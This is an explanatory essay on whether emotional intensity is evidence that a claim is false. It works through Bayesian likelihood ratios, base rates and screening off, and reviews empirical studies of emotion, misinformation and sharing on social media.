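# Is the emotional intensity of a claim evidence that it is false?

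## What would it mean for emotion to be evidence of falsehood?

Advice on spotting misinformation often tells readers to be more doubtful of claims that make them furious or bring them to tears. The reasoning is that people who make up claims write them to stir emotion, and that emotional stories spread. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has shown videos based on this idea to millions of users. Whether the advice is sound depends partly on how true and false claims differ, and partly on what makes a feature of a claim count as evidence.

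In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food delivery company accused it of giving each driver a "desperation score". A driver who logged on late and accepted every $3 order without hesitation would get a high score, and the system would then stop showing them well-paid orders. The user wrote that full-time drivers "get grinded into dust" and that managers talked about squeezing "human assets", not "fathers and mothers trying to pay rent" (Fortune, 2026). The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views.

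This claim might naturally seem too outrageous to be true, and it was false. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton describes asking the "whistleblower" for proof and receiving a photo of an employee badge and an 18-page technical document. Google's Gemini detected a watermark showing that Google's own AI had made or edited the badge. A former ridesharing engineer found mistakes throughout the document. When Newton asked for a name, the source said goodbye and deleted the account. Newton advises readers to be most suspicious online "when someone is baiting you into outrage".

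Someone following the same instinct would have wrongly dismissed another claim about the same industry as too outrageous. Between May 2017 and September 2019, DoorDash used customers' tips to cover pay it had already guaranteed its couriers, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash to Pay $16.8 Million in Back Pay to New York Couriers* (2025). On an order with $10 guaranteed, a $3 tip saved the company $3, and the courier still got $10. DoorDash settled with the state but maintained that it had represented its pay practices properly.

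### Four things that "emotional" can mean

The word "emotional" can describe at least four different features of the desperation-score post. Emotional wording is the charged language of the claim, such as "grinded into dust". Emotional content is the moving or shocking nature of the event claimed, here a company working out how desperate its drivers are so that it can pay them less. That event would be shocking even if described plainly. Emotional reaction is what readers feel or express in response, such as angry replies. Virality is how far and fast people pass the claim on, which isn't an emotion but is easily mistaken for a sign of one.

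Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Rewriting the post in the style of an annual report ("the dispatch system estimates each driver's minimum acceptable fare and allocates orders accordingly") would change only the wording, provided readers saw through it and got just as angry. If the post kept its vocabulary, fury and audience but complained that the app had moved a button, its content would be trivial. The reaction depends on who is reading. The original post might enrage drivers and amuse people who take it for a prank, and both groups might forward it equally often. Virality can also change on its own, since the same post, published when few people were online, could have infuriated its first hundred readers and spread no further.

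People also confuse the outrageous with the improbable. The fake document ended with a proposal to listen through drivers' phones for crying and arguments, and to adjust their pay offers to match. This proposal is a good reason to doubt the document, mainly because companies don't put sinister plans in writing, as the engineer told Newton. A report that a child has drowned in a lake is at least as moving, but it isn't improbable. Someone who doubts the phone story and believes the drowning is relying on knowledge of what usually happens, and the emotion may not affect either judgement.

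Research on misinformation easily shifts between these senses. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, a single paragraph on emotion covers a review of emotional rhetoric in health misinformation, a Twitter study of how far false stories spread and what feelings they elicited, and experiments that induced emotional states in people and examined their belief in false news. Any one of those findings could hold without the others. The experiments concern the reader's mood, which isn't a property of the claim.

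Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, criticise earlier work for not separating people's mood from their response to the news. They asked 422 people how they had felt over the past few days and then, after each of 24 real and false news items about COVID-19, how that item made them feel. Even when reactions are measured separately from mood, they are hard to interpret, because people get angry at a falsehood both when they believe it and when they recognise it as false. *Angry but Accurate* (2026), on the people who challenge misinformation on Twitter, cites a study in which ordinary users' rebuttals were angrier than the misinformation they answered, so the anger in a thread may come largely from people correcting false claims.

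Phillips and colleagues raise a related problem with earlier studies, which compared emotional posts with unemotional ones that also made different factual claims. Nobody could tell whether the language or the claim caused the results. For two of their experiments, they took false stories from Snopes and other fact-checking organisations and wrote a charged and a flat version of each, keeping the core claim the same. They concede that adding emotional language changed the claims somewhat. They also chose many of their pairs by asking people how much negative emotion each version made them feel, so they used people's reactions to measure the wording. The four senses are hard to separate completely, even for researchers who set out to do it.

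### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

In everyday speech "evidence" often means something close to proof. Lawyers and statisticians use the word for much less. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), an item is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable", so long as the fact matters to the case. The likelihood ratio measures how strong that tendency is. For emotion and falsehood, it is how many times more common strong emotion is among false claims than among true ones:

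likelihood ratio = P(emotional | false) ÷ P(emotional | true)

The vertical bar means "given that the claim is". A ratio above 1 makes emotion evidence of falsehood, and a ratio below 1 makes it evidence of truth. If the ratio is exactly 1, emotion is not evidence either way. This can happen even if nearly every false claim is emotional, as long as true claims are emotional just as often. Measuring how common outrage is in hoaxes therefore can't show whether it is evidence of falsehood without the same measurement for true stories.

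Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a change of credence, which is the probability a person or system assigns to a claim being true. The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of falsehood are the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true, so a 20% chance of falsehood is odds of 1 to 4. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives:

odds of falsehood after noticing the emotion = odds before × likelihood ratio

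The chance that an emotional claim is false equals P(false) × P(emotional | false) ÷ P(emotional). The chance that it is true has the same form, with "true" in place of "false". Dividing the first by the second cancels P(emotional) and leaves the prior odds of falsehood, P(false) ÷ P(true), times the ratio P(emotional | false) ÷ P(emotional | true).

As an invented example, say that 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and that 30% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones are highly emotional. A false claim is then 1.5 times as likely as a true one to be highly emotional, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Of the 220 highly emotional claims, 60 are false and 160 are true. Knowing that a claim is highly emotional therefore raises the probability that it is false from 20% to 27%, though 73% of highly emotional claims are still true.

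Emotion in this stream is therefore evidence of falsehood, even though an emotional claim is still much more likely to be true than false. Confusing the two is a version of the base-rate fallacy, which mistakes the effect of one piece of evidence for the conclusion that all the evidence supports. A calm tone is weak evidence of truth. Of the 780 unemotional claims, 140 (18%) are false.

Emotion has to be far more common among false claims than among true ones before disbelief is the right response. If 20% of claims are false, emotion must be four times as common among the false ones just to make an emotional claim as likely to be false as true. Suppose every false claim in the invented stream were highly emotional, and so were 20% of the true ones. An emotional claim would then be false only 56% of the time, because there would be 160 emotional true claims alongside the 200 false ones.

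### Base rates and calibration

The 20% at the start of the example is the base rate, the share of claims in a given stream that are false, before considering any particular feature. It varies widely between streams. Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that misinformation made up about 20% of posts on public-interest topics on TikTok and about 2% on LinkedIn, with each post weighted by how many people saw it. TikTok's share had risen to about 25% by the second round, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*. For that round, professional fact-checkers judged samples of 500 posts per platform in each of four countries (Science Feedback, *SIMODS Report 2*, 2026). These rates cover only a handful of contested topics, such as migration and the war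 in Ukraine, so they are a poor guide to posts about recipes or football.

If we apply the invented ratio of 1.5 to those figures and treat every post as a claim that is either true or false, a 25% chance of falsehood becomes 33%, and a 2% chance becomes 3%. A reader should therefore have very different credences in equally angry posts on the two platforms, and nearly all of the difference comes from the base rate. The ratio might also differ between platforms, since people on LinkedIn and TikTok don't write alike.

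Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. A well-calibrated fact-checker who gives each of 100 claims a 73% chance of being true should find that about 73 of them are. In the invented stream, a checker who gave every emotional claim a 30% chance of being true would be badly calibrated, despite having noticed a real pattern. Calibration doesn't require using emotion, though. A checker who ignored tone and gave all 1,000 claims an 80% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated over the stream as a whole, but would miss a little information.

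### When another fact makes emotion redundant

How much information a claim's emotional intensity carries about whether it is false depends on what else the checker knows. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" for cases where knowing one fact removes all the information that another carried. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), is a barometer. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Once someone knows that the pressure has dropped, the reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm.

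The source of a claim could do to emotion what air pressure does to the barometer. Suppose that the 1,000 invented claims come from two outlets, a calm one that is fairly reliable and a loud one that is less so:

| Invented example | Claims | False | Highly emotional | False among the highly emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm outlet | 700 | 100 (14%) | 70 | 10 (14%) |
| Loud outlet | 300 | 100 (33%) | 150 | 50 (33%) |
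| Both together | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 220 | 60 (27%) |

The bottom row is the earlier example, with its ratio of 1.5. Within each outlet, however, emotional claims are false exactly as often as the rest. A reader who can't see the source should raise the probability that a claim is false from 20% to 27% on noticing the emotion, while one who knows the source should start from 14% or 33%, depending on the outlet, and stay there. The two readers see the same claims but know different things, and in that sense whether something is evidence depends on what a person already believes.

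Screening off is rarely this complete in practice. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* applies the idea to expertise. Once a listener has followed a full technical argument, the speaker's credentials still matter slightly, because a real expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument left out. Emotion could also remain slightly informative. For example, if an outlet writes calmly when it has documents and emotionally when it has only a rumour, its tone carries some information even to someone who knows the outlet well.

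The essay also warns that the separate strengths of two clues don't determine their joint strength, because the clues may overlap. A system that treated the four senses of "emotional" (wording, content, reaction and virality) as independent clues, each with a hypothetical likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the chance of falsehood from 20% to 56%. If all four reflect one underlying fact, the correct figure is 27%, the same as for one clue alone.

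### Correlation, added information and wise action

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether emotion correlates with falsehood across the claims people meet, whether it adds information once a reader knows the source and the content, and whether it is wise to act on it. As the two outlets show, emotion can correlate with falsehood without adding information beyond the source and the content. American courts make a roughly similar distinction. The standard for relevance is low, but under Rule 403, which Open Casebook reproduces, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of needlessly repeating what other evidence has established, substantially outweighs its value.

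The worry about prejudice applies here too. A clue that justifies a shift of seven percentage points can do harm if people who hear of it shift by fifty, or if the mistakes fall mostly on those with something true and terrible to report. A courier who complained in 2018 that DoorDash was using tips to cover guaranteed pay might well have sounded as angry as the Reddit hoaxer. Besides lowering their credence, people can also act on a clue by asking for evidence. Newton found the desperation-score story "hugely compelling" and asked its author for proof.

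## Are false claims more emotional than true ones?

Most researchers who have compared false or unreliable material with true or reliable material have found the former more emotional. The gap is usually small and varies with the emotion. Surprise is more consistently associated with falsehood than anger is, and sadness has a slight association with truth. The gap also depends on what the researchers meant by "emotional", and some of the most cited results concern readers' reactions rather than the wording of the claims.

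Few of these researchers report a likelihood ratio. Most report distances between distributions, odds ratios, regression coefficients or test statistics, and most of these figures can be converted into likelihood ratios with an assumption or two. In a sample of a hundred thousand posts, a difference can be highly statistically significant and still be almost useless for judging a single new post.

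### Replies to true and false rumours

In *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one tweet, and at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated each rumour. They mainly studied how far and fast rumours spread, with emotion as a side question. They had found that false rumours were more novel than true ones, so they looked for signs of surprise in the replies to see whether users noticed the novelty.

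They used a lexicon from the National Research Council Canada that links about 140,000 English words to eight emotions: anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust. For each reply, they calculated the fraction of words related to each emotion, then scaled the eight fractions to add up to one. Replies to false rumours contained more surprise and disgust. Replies to true rumours contained more joy, trust, anticipation and sadness. The abstract adds fear to the emotions that false stories inspired. Anger is on neither list, so these results don't support the advice to distrust whatever makes people angry.

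The size of each difference is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. To see what that means, imagine a moderator who picks a cut-off for disgust and calls a rumour false whenever the replies exceed it. The cut-off catches some share of the false rumours, *a*, and wrongly catches some share of the true ones, *b*. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between *a* and *b* that any single cut-off can produce. If true and false rumours are equally common, the moderator's accuracy is the average of *a* and 1 − *b*:

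accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) ÷ 2 = 50% + (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2

The best possible accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as tossing a coin, plus half the distance. For disgust the distance was 0.102, so a moderator using disgust alone would be right at most 55% of the time. For surprise, the strongest of the eight emotions, the distance was 0.205, which gives about 60%. The distances in the other direction were smaller, at 0.061 for joy and 0.037 for sadness, so a moderator who treated sad replies as a sign of truth would be right about 52% of the time.

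To turn a distance into a likelihood ratio, we have to guess where the best cut-off lies. If 20% of true rumours score above it, then about 30% of false ones do for disgust and 40% for surprise, giving ratios of 1.5 and 2.0. If half of true rumours score above it, the ratios fall to 1.2 and 1.4. The invented ratio of 1.5 in the previous section is therefore a reasonable approximation of the most famous real finding.

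Because the eight emotion weights for each reply add up to one, they describe the mix of emotions in a reply and not its intensity. A reply with one mildly surprised word and no other emotional word gets a surprise weight of one, the same as a reply full of astonishment. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore showed that false and true rumours provoke different emotions, not that false ones provoke more emotion. Grief and joy, which made up more of the mix in replies to true rumours, can be as strong as any other emotion.

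The team found the cascades by searching for replies that linked to a fact-checking site and working back to the original tweet, so every thread contained a link to a fact-check. Some of the surprise and disgust may come from people learning that the story was false. The team also had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, in case fact-checkers' choice of rumours had skewed the results. But the paper's main text uses that second sample only to confirm the results on spread, so the emotion figures rest on rumours that fact-checkers picked.

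### Outrage at unreliable sources

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) measured moral outrage, which is closer to what the advice is about. They defined it as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, and looked for it in the responses to 44,529 tweets that linked to news sites. In all four datasets, links to misinformation sources drew more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. The last column of the table below is a conversion, explained underneath.

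| Twitter dataset | Tweets | Odds ratio for outrage | Likelihood ratio, if 20% of responses to trustworthy links show outrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that Russia's Internet Research Agency posted, 2017 | 3,329 | 2.66 | 2.0 |
| Outlets that the agency had linked to, 2020–21 | 10,550 | 1.87 | 1.6 |
| Links posted by the same users, 2020–21 | 16,617 | 1.57 | 1.4 |
| Outlets rated on a continuous quality scale, 2020–21 | 14,033 | 1.35 | not comparable |

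The four odds ratios average 1.86, which means that the odds of outrage are 1.86 times as high in responses to misinformation links as in responses to trustworthy ones. The ratio between the shares of responses showing outrage is smaller, and the gap widens as outrage becomes more common. Suppose that 20% of responses to trustworthy links show outrage, which is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.86 gives odds of 0.465 for misinformation links, or a share of 32%, so outrage would be about 1.6 times as common. The 20% is an assumption. If the true share were 5%, outrage would be about 1.8 times as common, and if it were 50%, about 1.3 times.

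The average is rough because the 1.35 is the change in odds for one step along a scale of source quality, not a comparison of two groups, and the size of a step depends on the scale's design. Leaving out the 1.35 raises the average to about 2.0 and the likelihood ratio to 1.7, so including it makes little difference.

The third row deserves the most weight. People who share links from misinformation sites may have followers who are angrier in general. To account for this, McLoughlin and colleagues found users who had posted links from misinformation sources and collected the links to trustworthy sources that those same users had posted, so both kinds of link went to roughly the same audience. The odds ratio in this dataset was 1.57, lower than in either of the Russian datasets, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.4. On Facebook, where the team counted clicks on the "angry" button for about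 a million links, the audience-matched dataset also showed the smallest gap of the four. Some of the drop may come from the different list of outlets in the matched data, but at least part of the outrage in the other datasets probably comes from the audience rather than the links.

All of these figures compare sources rather than individual claims. The team counted a link as misinformation if professional organisations rated its outlet as low in quality, even if that particular article was accurate. They checked that such outlets were more likely to produce articles that fact-checkers rated false or misleading, but they still call it a "major limitation" that the method infers an article's quality from that of its source.

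An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a stream contains 100 stories from low-quality outlets, 30% of them false, and 100 from trustworthy outlets, 5% of them false. Readers react with outrage to 32% of the low-quality outlets' stories and 20% of the trustworthy outlets', whether or not the individual story is true. Of the 35 false stories, 30 come from low-quality outlets, so about 30% of false stories provoke outrage. Of the 165 true stories, 70 come from low-quality outlets, so about 25% of true stories do. The likelihood ratio is 1.6 for outrage as evidence of a low-quality source but only 1.2 for outrage as evidence of a false claim, and the second ratio falls to 1 for anyone who already knows the outlet. The real ratio for false claims could be higher if, within low-quality outlets, false stories provoke more outrage than true ones, but source-level labels can't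 show whether they do.

McLoughlin and colleagues used individually fact-checked headlines in two experiments. They chose both true and false headlines that were high or low in outrage to test how outrage affects sharing and belief, so the experiments don't show how often outrage and falsehood occur together outside the experiments.

*Analysis of Emotion in Rumour Threads on Social Media* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found more anger, fear and pessimism in threads about rumours than in other threads, and more positive emotion in the others. This doesn't show that false claims are more emotional, because a rumour can be true. People in a thread about an unconfirmed explosion may well be anxious because nobody yet knows whether it happened.

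### The wording of the claims

Before anyone has replied to a claim, a fact-checker has only its wording and content to go on. So emotion can be a useful early warning only if the text of false claims differs in emotion from the text of true ones.

*The fingerprints of misinformation* (2022) compares more than 92,000 articles. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at ESADE Business School who conducted the study, reports that misinformation sources are "10 times more negative than reliable sources" and rely 37% more on moral values. The summary doesn't explain how he calculated the factor of ten, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a likelihood ratio.

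Sentiment analysis typically gives each text a score that can be negative, zero or positive, and Carrasco-Farré describes reliable sources as "neutral in tone". Their average score should therefore be close to zero, so dividing by it gives a very large ratio that changes greatly with small changes in the average. With invented scores of −0.10 for misinformation and −0.01 for reliable sources, misinformation is ten times as negative. If reliable sources scored −0.02 instead, it would be five times as negative. If they scored +0.01, the ratio would be minus ten, which has no sensible interpretation. Yet the gap between the two groups stays between 0.08 and 0.11 in all three cases. The difference may still be real, but "ten times" doesn't show whether it is large or small.

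The comparison also includes hate speech and clickbait as types of misinformation, alongside fake news, conspiracy theories, junk science and rumours. Neither hate speech nor clickbait has to be false, and hate speech is negative almost by definition, so including them may explain some of the extra negativity.

*Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation* (Schlicht, 2025) used verdicts on individual claims rather than source-level labels. The dataset contained 23,786 statements rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, between 2010 and 2024. About 47% were false (rated "False" or "Pants on Fire"), about 23% were accurate ("True" or "Mostly True"), and the rest were in between. A program called VADER scored the sentiment of each statement from −1 to +1. False statements were significantly more negative than accurate ones (p < 0.001).

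When every accurate statement is paired with every false one, the false statement is the more negative in about 52% of pairs. If sentiment were unrelated to accuracy, the figure would be 50%. This estimate comes from the paper's Mann-Whitney test, which counts how often one side scores higher. The count was about 32 million out of about 61 million pairs (roughly 11,200 false statements times 5,500 accurate ones). Because the paper gives the shares of false and accurate statements only as rounded percentages, the figure could be anywhere from 51% to 54%. The paper also prints an average for each group, but both are −0.065, which must be a mistake, since the test found a clear difference between them.

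If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and the cut-off is set so that 20% of accurate statements count as highly negative, then about 22% of false ones do too. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so a highly negative score would raise a 20% chance of falsehood to a bit under 22%. The bell curves are a crude assumption, but no reasonable alternative would make 52% a strong clue.

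The gap also changed over time. From 2010 to 2014, false and accurate statements were both close to neutral and differed little, so a rule based on emotion would have been nearly useless for telling them apart. False statements then became more negative, and the gap widened in 2015–2019. It narrowed again in 2020–2024 because accurate statements had turned negative as well. Schlicht concludes that sentiment may now be a less reliable signal than it was in 2015–2019.

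The change in who was speaking may explain much of this. In the early years, most statements came from named politicians, who were right about as often as they were wrong and whose statements were neutral or positive in tone. By 2020–2024, the leading sources were social networks such as Facebook and X, whose posts were mostly false and more negative. This looks a lot like the calm and loud outlets in the previous section, where emotion correlates with falsehood because both vary with the source. Schlicht didn't test whether the gap remains among statements from the same source.

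Another reason for caution is that VADER scored PolitiFact's one-sentence summaries of the claims, because the original posts were often images or no longer available. Schlicht calls these summaries "sanitized". They leave out capital letters, insults and pleas to share, so the difference in wording between false and true claims could well be larger in the original posts.

Reali (2025), in *Fake News are Easier, More Emotional and Less Complex*, split about 1,500 full Spanish news articles, real and fake, into 6,381 fake and 9,229 real sentences. She looked up their words in a dictionary that rates how pleasant or unpleasant a word is (valence) and how stirring it is (arousal). Words in fake news were slightly more extreme in valence, whether pleasant or unpleasant. The test gave t = 2.21, which with that many sentences is a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. Assuming bell curves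 as before, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05.

Arousal, which is closer to what people mean by emotional intensity, did not differ significantly between fake and real news. When Reali put all the features into one model, higher arousal was, if anything, associated with real news, but this was not significant either. "More Emotional" in the paper's title therefore refers to a tiny difference in one of two measures. Fake stories differed more reliably in having shorter sentences, fewer prepositions and more familiar words, so counting prepositions would be a better way to spot Spanish fake news than measuring emotion.

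Two older papers disagree on whether false information expresses more anger. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) reports significantly more anger in fake news and more joy in true news. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distances for anger range from 0.10 to 0.28, depending on which groups of news items it compares, so using anger to tell fake news from true news would be at most 64% accurate. *An Emotional Analysis of False Information in Social Media and News Articles* (2019) finds no significant difference in anger in either news articles or social media posts, although joy, disgust and surprise did differ. Both papers match words against emotion lexicons, and a result of this size can easily depend on which words a lexicon lists under "anger".

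The evidence is most one-sided for health information. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a systematic review found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in misinformation than in factual information in 14 of 15 studies. That is good evidence that the difference exists, but the count doesn't measure how large it is. The difference may also be partly between institutions and other writers, because factual health information often comes from agencies and journals that write flatly about everything.

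*Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content* found that false stories about COVID-19 used more emotional words than factual content did, especially fear words. But the false stories lacked the emotional punctuation that people associate with hysterical posts, so a reader who looks for exclamation marks would miss them.

Studies in different languages disagree about how false statements differ emotionally from true ones. In her review of earlier research, Reali describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues which concluded that deceptive statements in English contain more negative emotion words. Studies in Polish and Spanish found that false statements contained more positive words, and one in Dutch found no difference in negative ones. Several of these findings come from experiments in which researchers asked people to lie, and inventing a story on the spot is different from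 passing on a false story one believes. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that false claims have a characteristic emotional tone.

### A large ratio, and one that runs the other way

The difference is much larger in one recent dataset. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, collected 2,216 claims fact-checked between 2019 and 2025 and had each one labelled for how it misleads and how emotionally arousing it is. Of the misleading claims, 58.3% were highly arousing, compared with 12.7% of the non-misleading ones. With that likelihood ratio of 4.6, high arousal would raise a claim's chance of being false from 20% to 53%, making it more likely false than true.

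Yi nevertheless calls the association small because its Cramér's V, a statistic that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.157. The two descriptions are compatible because only 63 of the messages were non-misleading, and when one group is that rare, Cramér's V stays low almost regardless of how much the groups differ. Even if none of the 63 had been highly arousing, V for a simple split between high arousal and everything else would have been only about 0.2. The ratio is the relevant figure for a reader using a claim's emotional intensity to judge whether it is false.

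The ratio is weak evidence because only eight of the 63 true messages (12.7%) were highly arousing. If eight more of them had been, the ratio would have been half as large. The true messages were also unusual, because someone at a fact-checking organisation had thought each one doubtful enough to investigate.

The labels are a bigger worry. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, proposed them after extracting the evidence from the fact-check article, and human annotators then verified them against the same evidence. Both steps therefore used information that could reveal whether a message was misleading, which could easily make a false claim about vaccines seem more alarming than a similar true one. When GPT-5.6 Sol later received only the claim and its context, without the fact-check, it recovered the "high arousal" label well, scoring 0.87 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false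 alarms. This suggests that the cues are at least partly in the message, but the support is weak because the same model had proposed the labels. Ratings of the same claims by people who had never seen the verdicts would be far more convincing.

Yi's arousal label also mixes two senses of "emotional". The definition concerns the response that the content is likely to evoke, but the description of the "high" level concerns presentation (urgent, alarming or emotionally charged). None of the other studies here isolates emotional content either. To do that, researchers would have to describe every claimed event in the same flat style, ask people who don't know the verdicts how shocking each event would be, and compare the true events with the false ones. The answer isn't obvious, because true stories of war, abuse and fatal accidents can be as shocking as anything people invent.

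*Angry but Accurate* reports the opposite result for tweets about COVID-19. A language model sorted 264,737 tweets from 2020 and 2021 into those supporting false claims and those opposing them, and a second model scored their emotions. The opposing tweets were sadder, angrier and more disgusted, but the differences were again small. In a random pair with one tweet from each group, the opposing tweet is angrier about 55% of the time and sadder about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. If 20% of the opposing tweets count as very angry, then on the bell-curve assumption about 15% of the supporting ones do. The likelihood ratio is then roughly 0.8, so anger in this sample is weak evidence that a tweet opposes a false claim.

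Surprise, by contrast, was slightly more common in tweets that supported false claims, as it was in the replies that Vosoughi and colleagues studied. The sorting model was right about 83% of the time on test data, and its mistakes would tend to make the differences between the groups look smaller. Also, a tweet that opposes a false claim isn't necessarily true, since it may make a different false claim.

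The reversal is mostly compatible with the other studies, because *Angry but Accurate* uses a different kind of true claim. Studies that compare hoaxes with newspaper articles take their true claims from journalists, who are expected to sound calm, whereas *Angry but Accurate* takes them from people arguing with strangers during a pandemic. Much of the emotional difference that the other studies attribute to falsehood may be the ordinary difference between professional and amateur writing, and most of what people read on social media is written by amateurs.

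### The findings side by side

The ratios below are approximate. All but the one from *RCMN* are based on the assumption that about 20% of the true or reliable items count as highly emotional and, where the researchers gave no threshold, that emotional intensity follows bell curves.

| Study | Sense of "emotional" | How the researchers decided what was false | Approximate strength |
|---|---|---|---|
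| Vosoughi and colleagues | Reaction: mix of emotions in replies | Fact-checks of each rumour | 2.0 for surprise, 1.5 for disgust; below 1 for sadness and joy |
| McLoughlin and colleagues | Reaction: moral outrage in responses | Quality of the source | 1.6 on average, 1.4 with matched audiences; lower for individual claims if outrage depends only on the outlet |
| Carrasco-Farré | Wording: negative tone | Type of source | "10 times more negative", which doesn't convert |
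| Schlicht | Wording: negative tone of PolitiFact's summaries | Fact-checks of each statement | 1.1, and changing over time |
| Reali | Wording: extreme and stirring words | Label on each article | 1.05 for extreme words; no significant difference for stirring ones |
| Yi | Wording and likely reaction together | Annotators who had the fact-check | 4.6, from only 63 non-misleading messages |
| *Angry but Accurate* | Wording: anger in tweets | A model's judgement of whether the tweet supports a false claim | 0.8, so anger leans towards truth |

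## Does emotion make claims spread, and is wide spread a warning sign?

Even if false claims are only slightly more emotional than true ones, emotion could still affect which claims reach people. The usual argument is that emotional claims spread further and that widely shared claims tend to be false. There is fairly good evidence that people share moral and outraged language more, though the effect is modest and doesn't extend to negative news in general. Whether false claims appear to spread further than true ones depends heavily on who chose which claims to check.

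### Moral words and retweets

Berger and Milkman's 2012 study of which New York Times articles readers emailed most is an early source for the idea that emotion drives sharing. Readers emailed articles that evoked awe, anger or anxiety more than others, and sad articles less. Berger and Milkman attributed this to arousal, arguing that anger and awe stir people to act, whereas sadness tends to make them passive. Readers also emailed positive articles more than negative ones, so the study doesn't support the idea that bad news spreads fastest.

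Research on Twitter has focused on words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". In 2017, William Brady and colleagues counted such words in tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reanalysed the same data and got the same result, with increases of 17% to 24% depending on the topic. They then tried the method on six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of them, by 15% for tweets about COVID-19 and 28% for tweets about the Mueller report. In the other four, the words made no significant difference or predicted fewer retweets. After they adjusted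 for the same factors as the original study, such as the poster's follower count, the COVID-19 effect shrank to a non-significant 1%.

Burton and colleagues also ran the analysis on a deliberately meaningless measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Each extra X, Y or Z predicted 8% more retweets in the COVID-19 tweets, 12% more in the Mueller tweets and 13% more in the #MeToo tweets. In five of the six collections, this count predicted retweets better than the number of moral-emotional words did. Tweet length might explain part of both results, because longer tweets contain more of every letter and more of every kind of word. The findings don't rule out moral contagion, but they show that this kind of evidence can make a meaningless pattern look just as convincing.

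Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) replied with new data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the original study on 849,266 tweets, using a method they had committed to in advance, and found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. They also pooled 27 studies from five independent laboratories and found an average increase of 12% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). At 12% per word, a tweet with three such words would get about 40% more retweets than a similar tweet with none.

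Committing to a method in advance addresses the worry that researchers can pick whichever analysis works. Pooling many studies also makes it unlikely that the pattern is a fluke of a few topics. But the pooled result is still only a correlation, and a pooled study of the letters X, Y and Z might well find a positive correlation too.

In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a separate team, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), reanalysed the nine datasets from the two earlier papers using language models instead of word lists. They found a significant effect in seven. In the COVID-19, Mueller and gun control data, moral content predicted more than three times as many retweets. These figures are for moral content with emotional language held constant, so they are better evidence that moral content spreads than that emotional content does. The model's labels for whether a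 tweet was moral matched human labels only 72% of the time.

### Why negative news can get fewer reactions

The largest study here seems to point the other way. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, analysed 6.1 million Facebook posts that 97 news organisations in six countries published between January 2020 and April 2024. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts. Shares did not differ significantly overall.

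The studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they count different things. Talaga and colleagues added all the reactions together, and the total consists mostly of likes. The Washington Post report *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), based on Facebook's internal documents, gives weekly totals of 63 billion likes and 429 million angry clicks, or about 147 likes for every angry click. People are reluctant to "like" bad news such as a plane crash, so a negative post could draw several times the usual anger and still end up with fewer reactions. Talaga and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, but they couldn't test it properly because their counts for individual reactions were unstable.

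Talaga and colleagues cite a study of the publisher Upworthy in which negative words in headlines led more people to click through to the story. Clicks can differ from reactions because someone can read about a murder without wanting to react to it publicly. Shares are the closest outcome to retweets, and the Facebook data show no clear advantage or disadvantage for negative posts in how often they are shared.

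The classifier's "negative" category also includes more than outrage. It marked a post as negative if the post reported a bad event or described an ordinary event in a negative tone, so a drowning and a corruption scandal both count. If Berger and Milkman are right that sadness discourages sharing and anger encourages it, the two effects could cancel out within this category.

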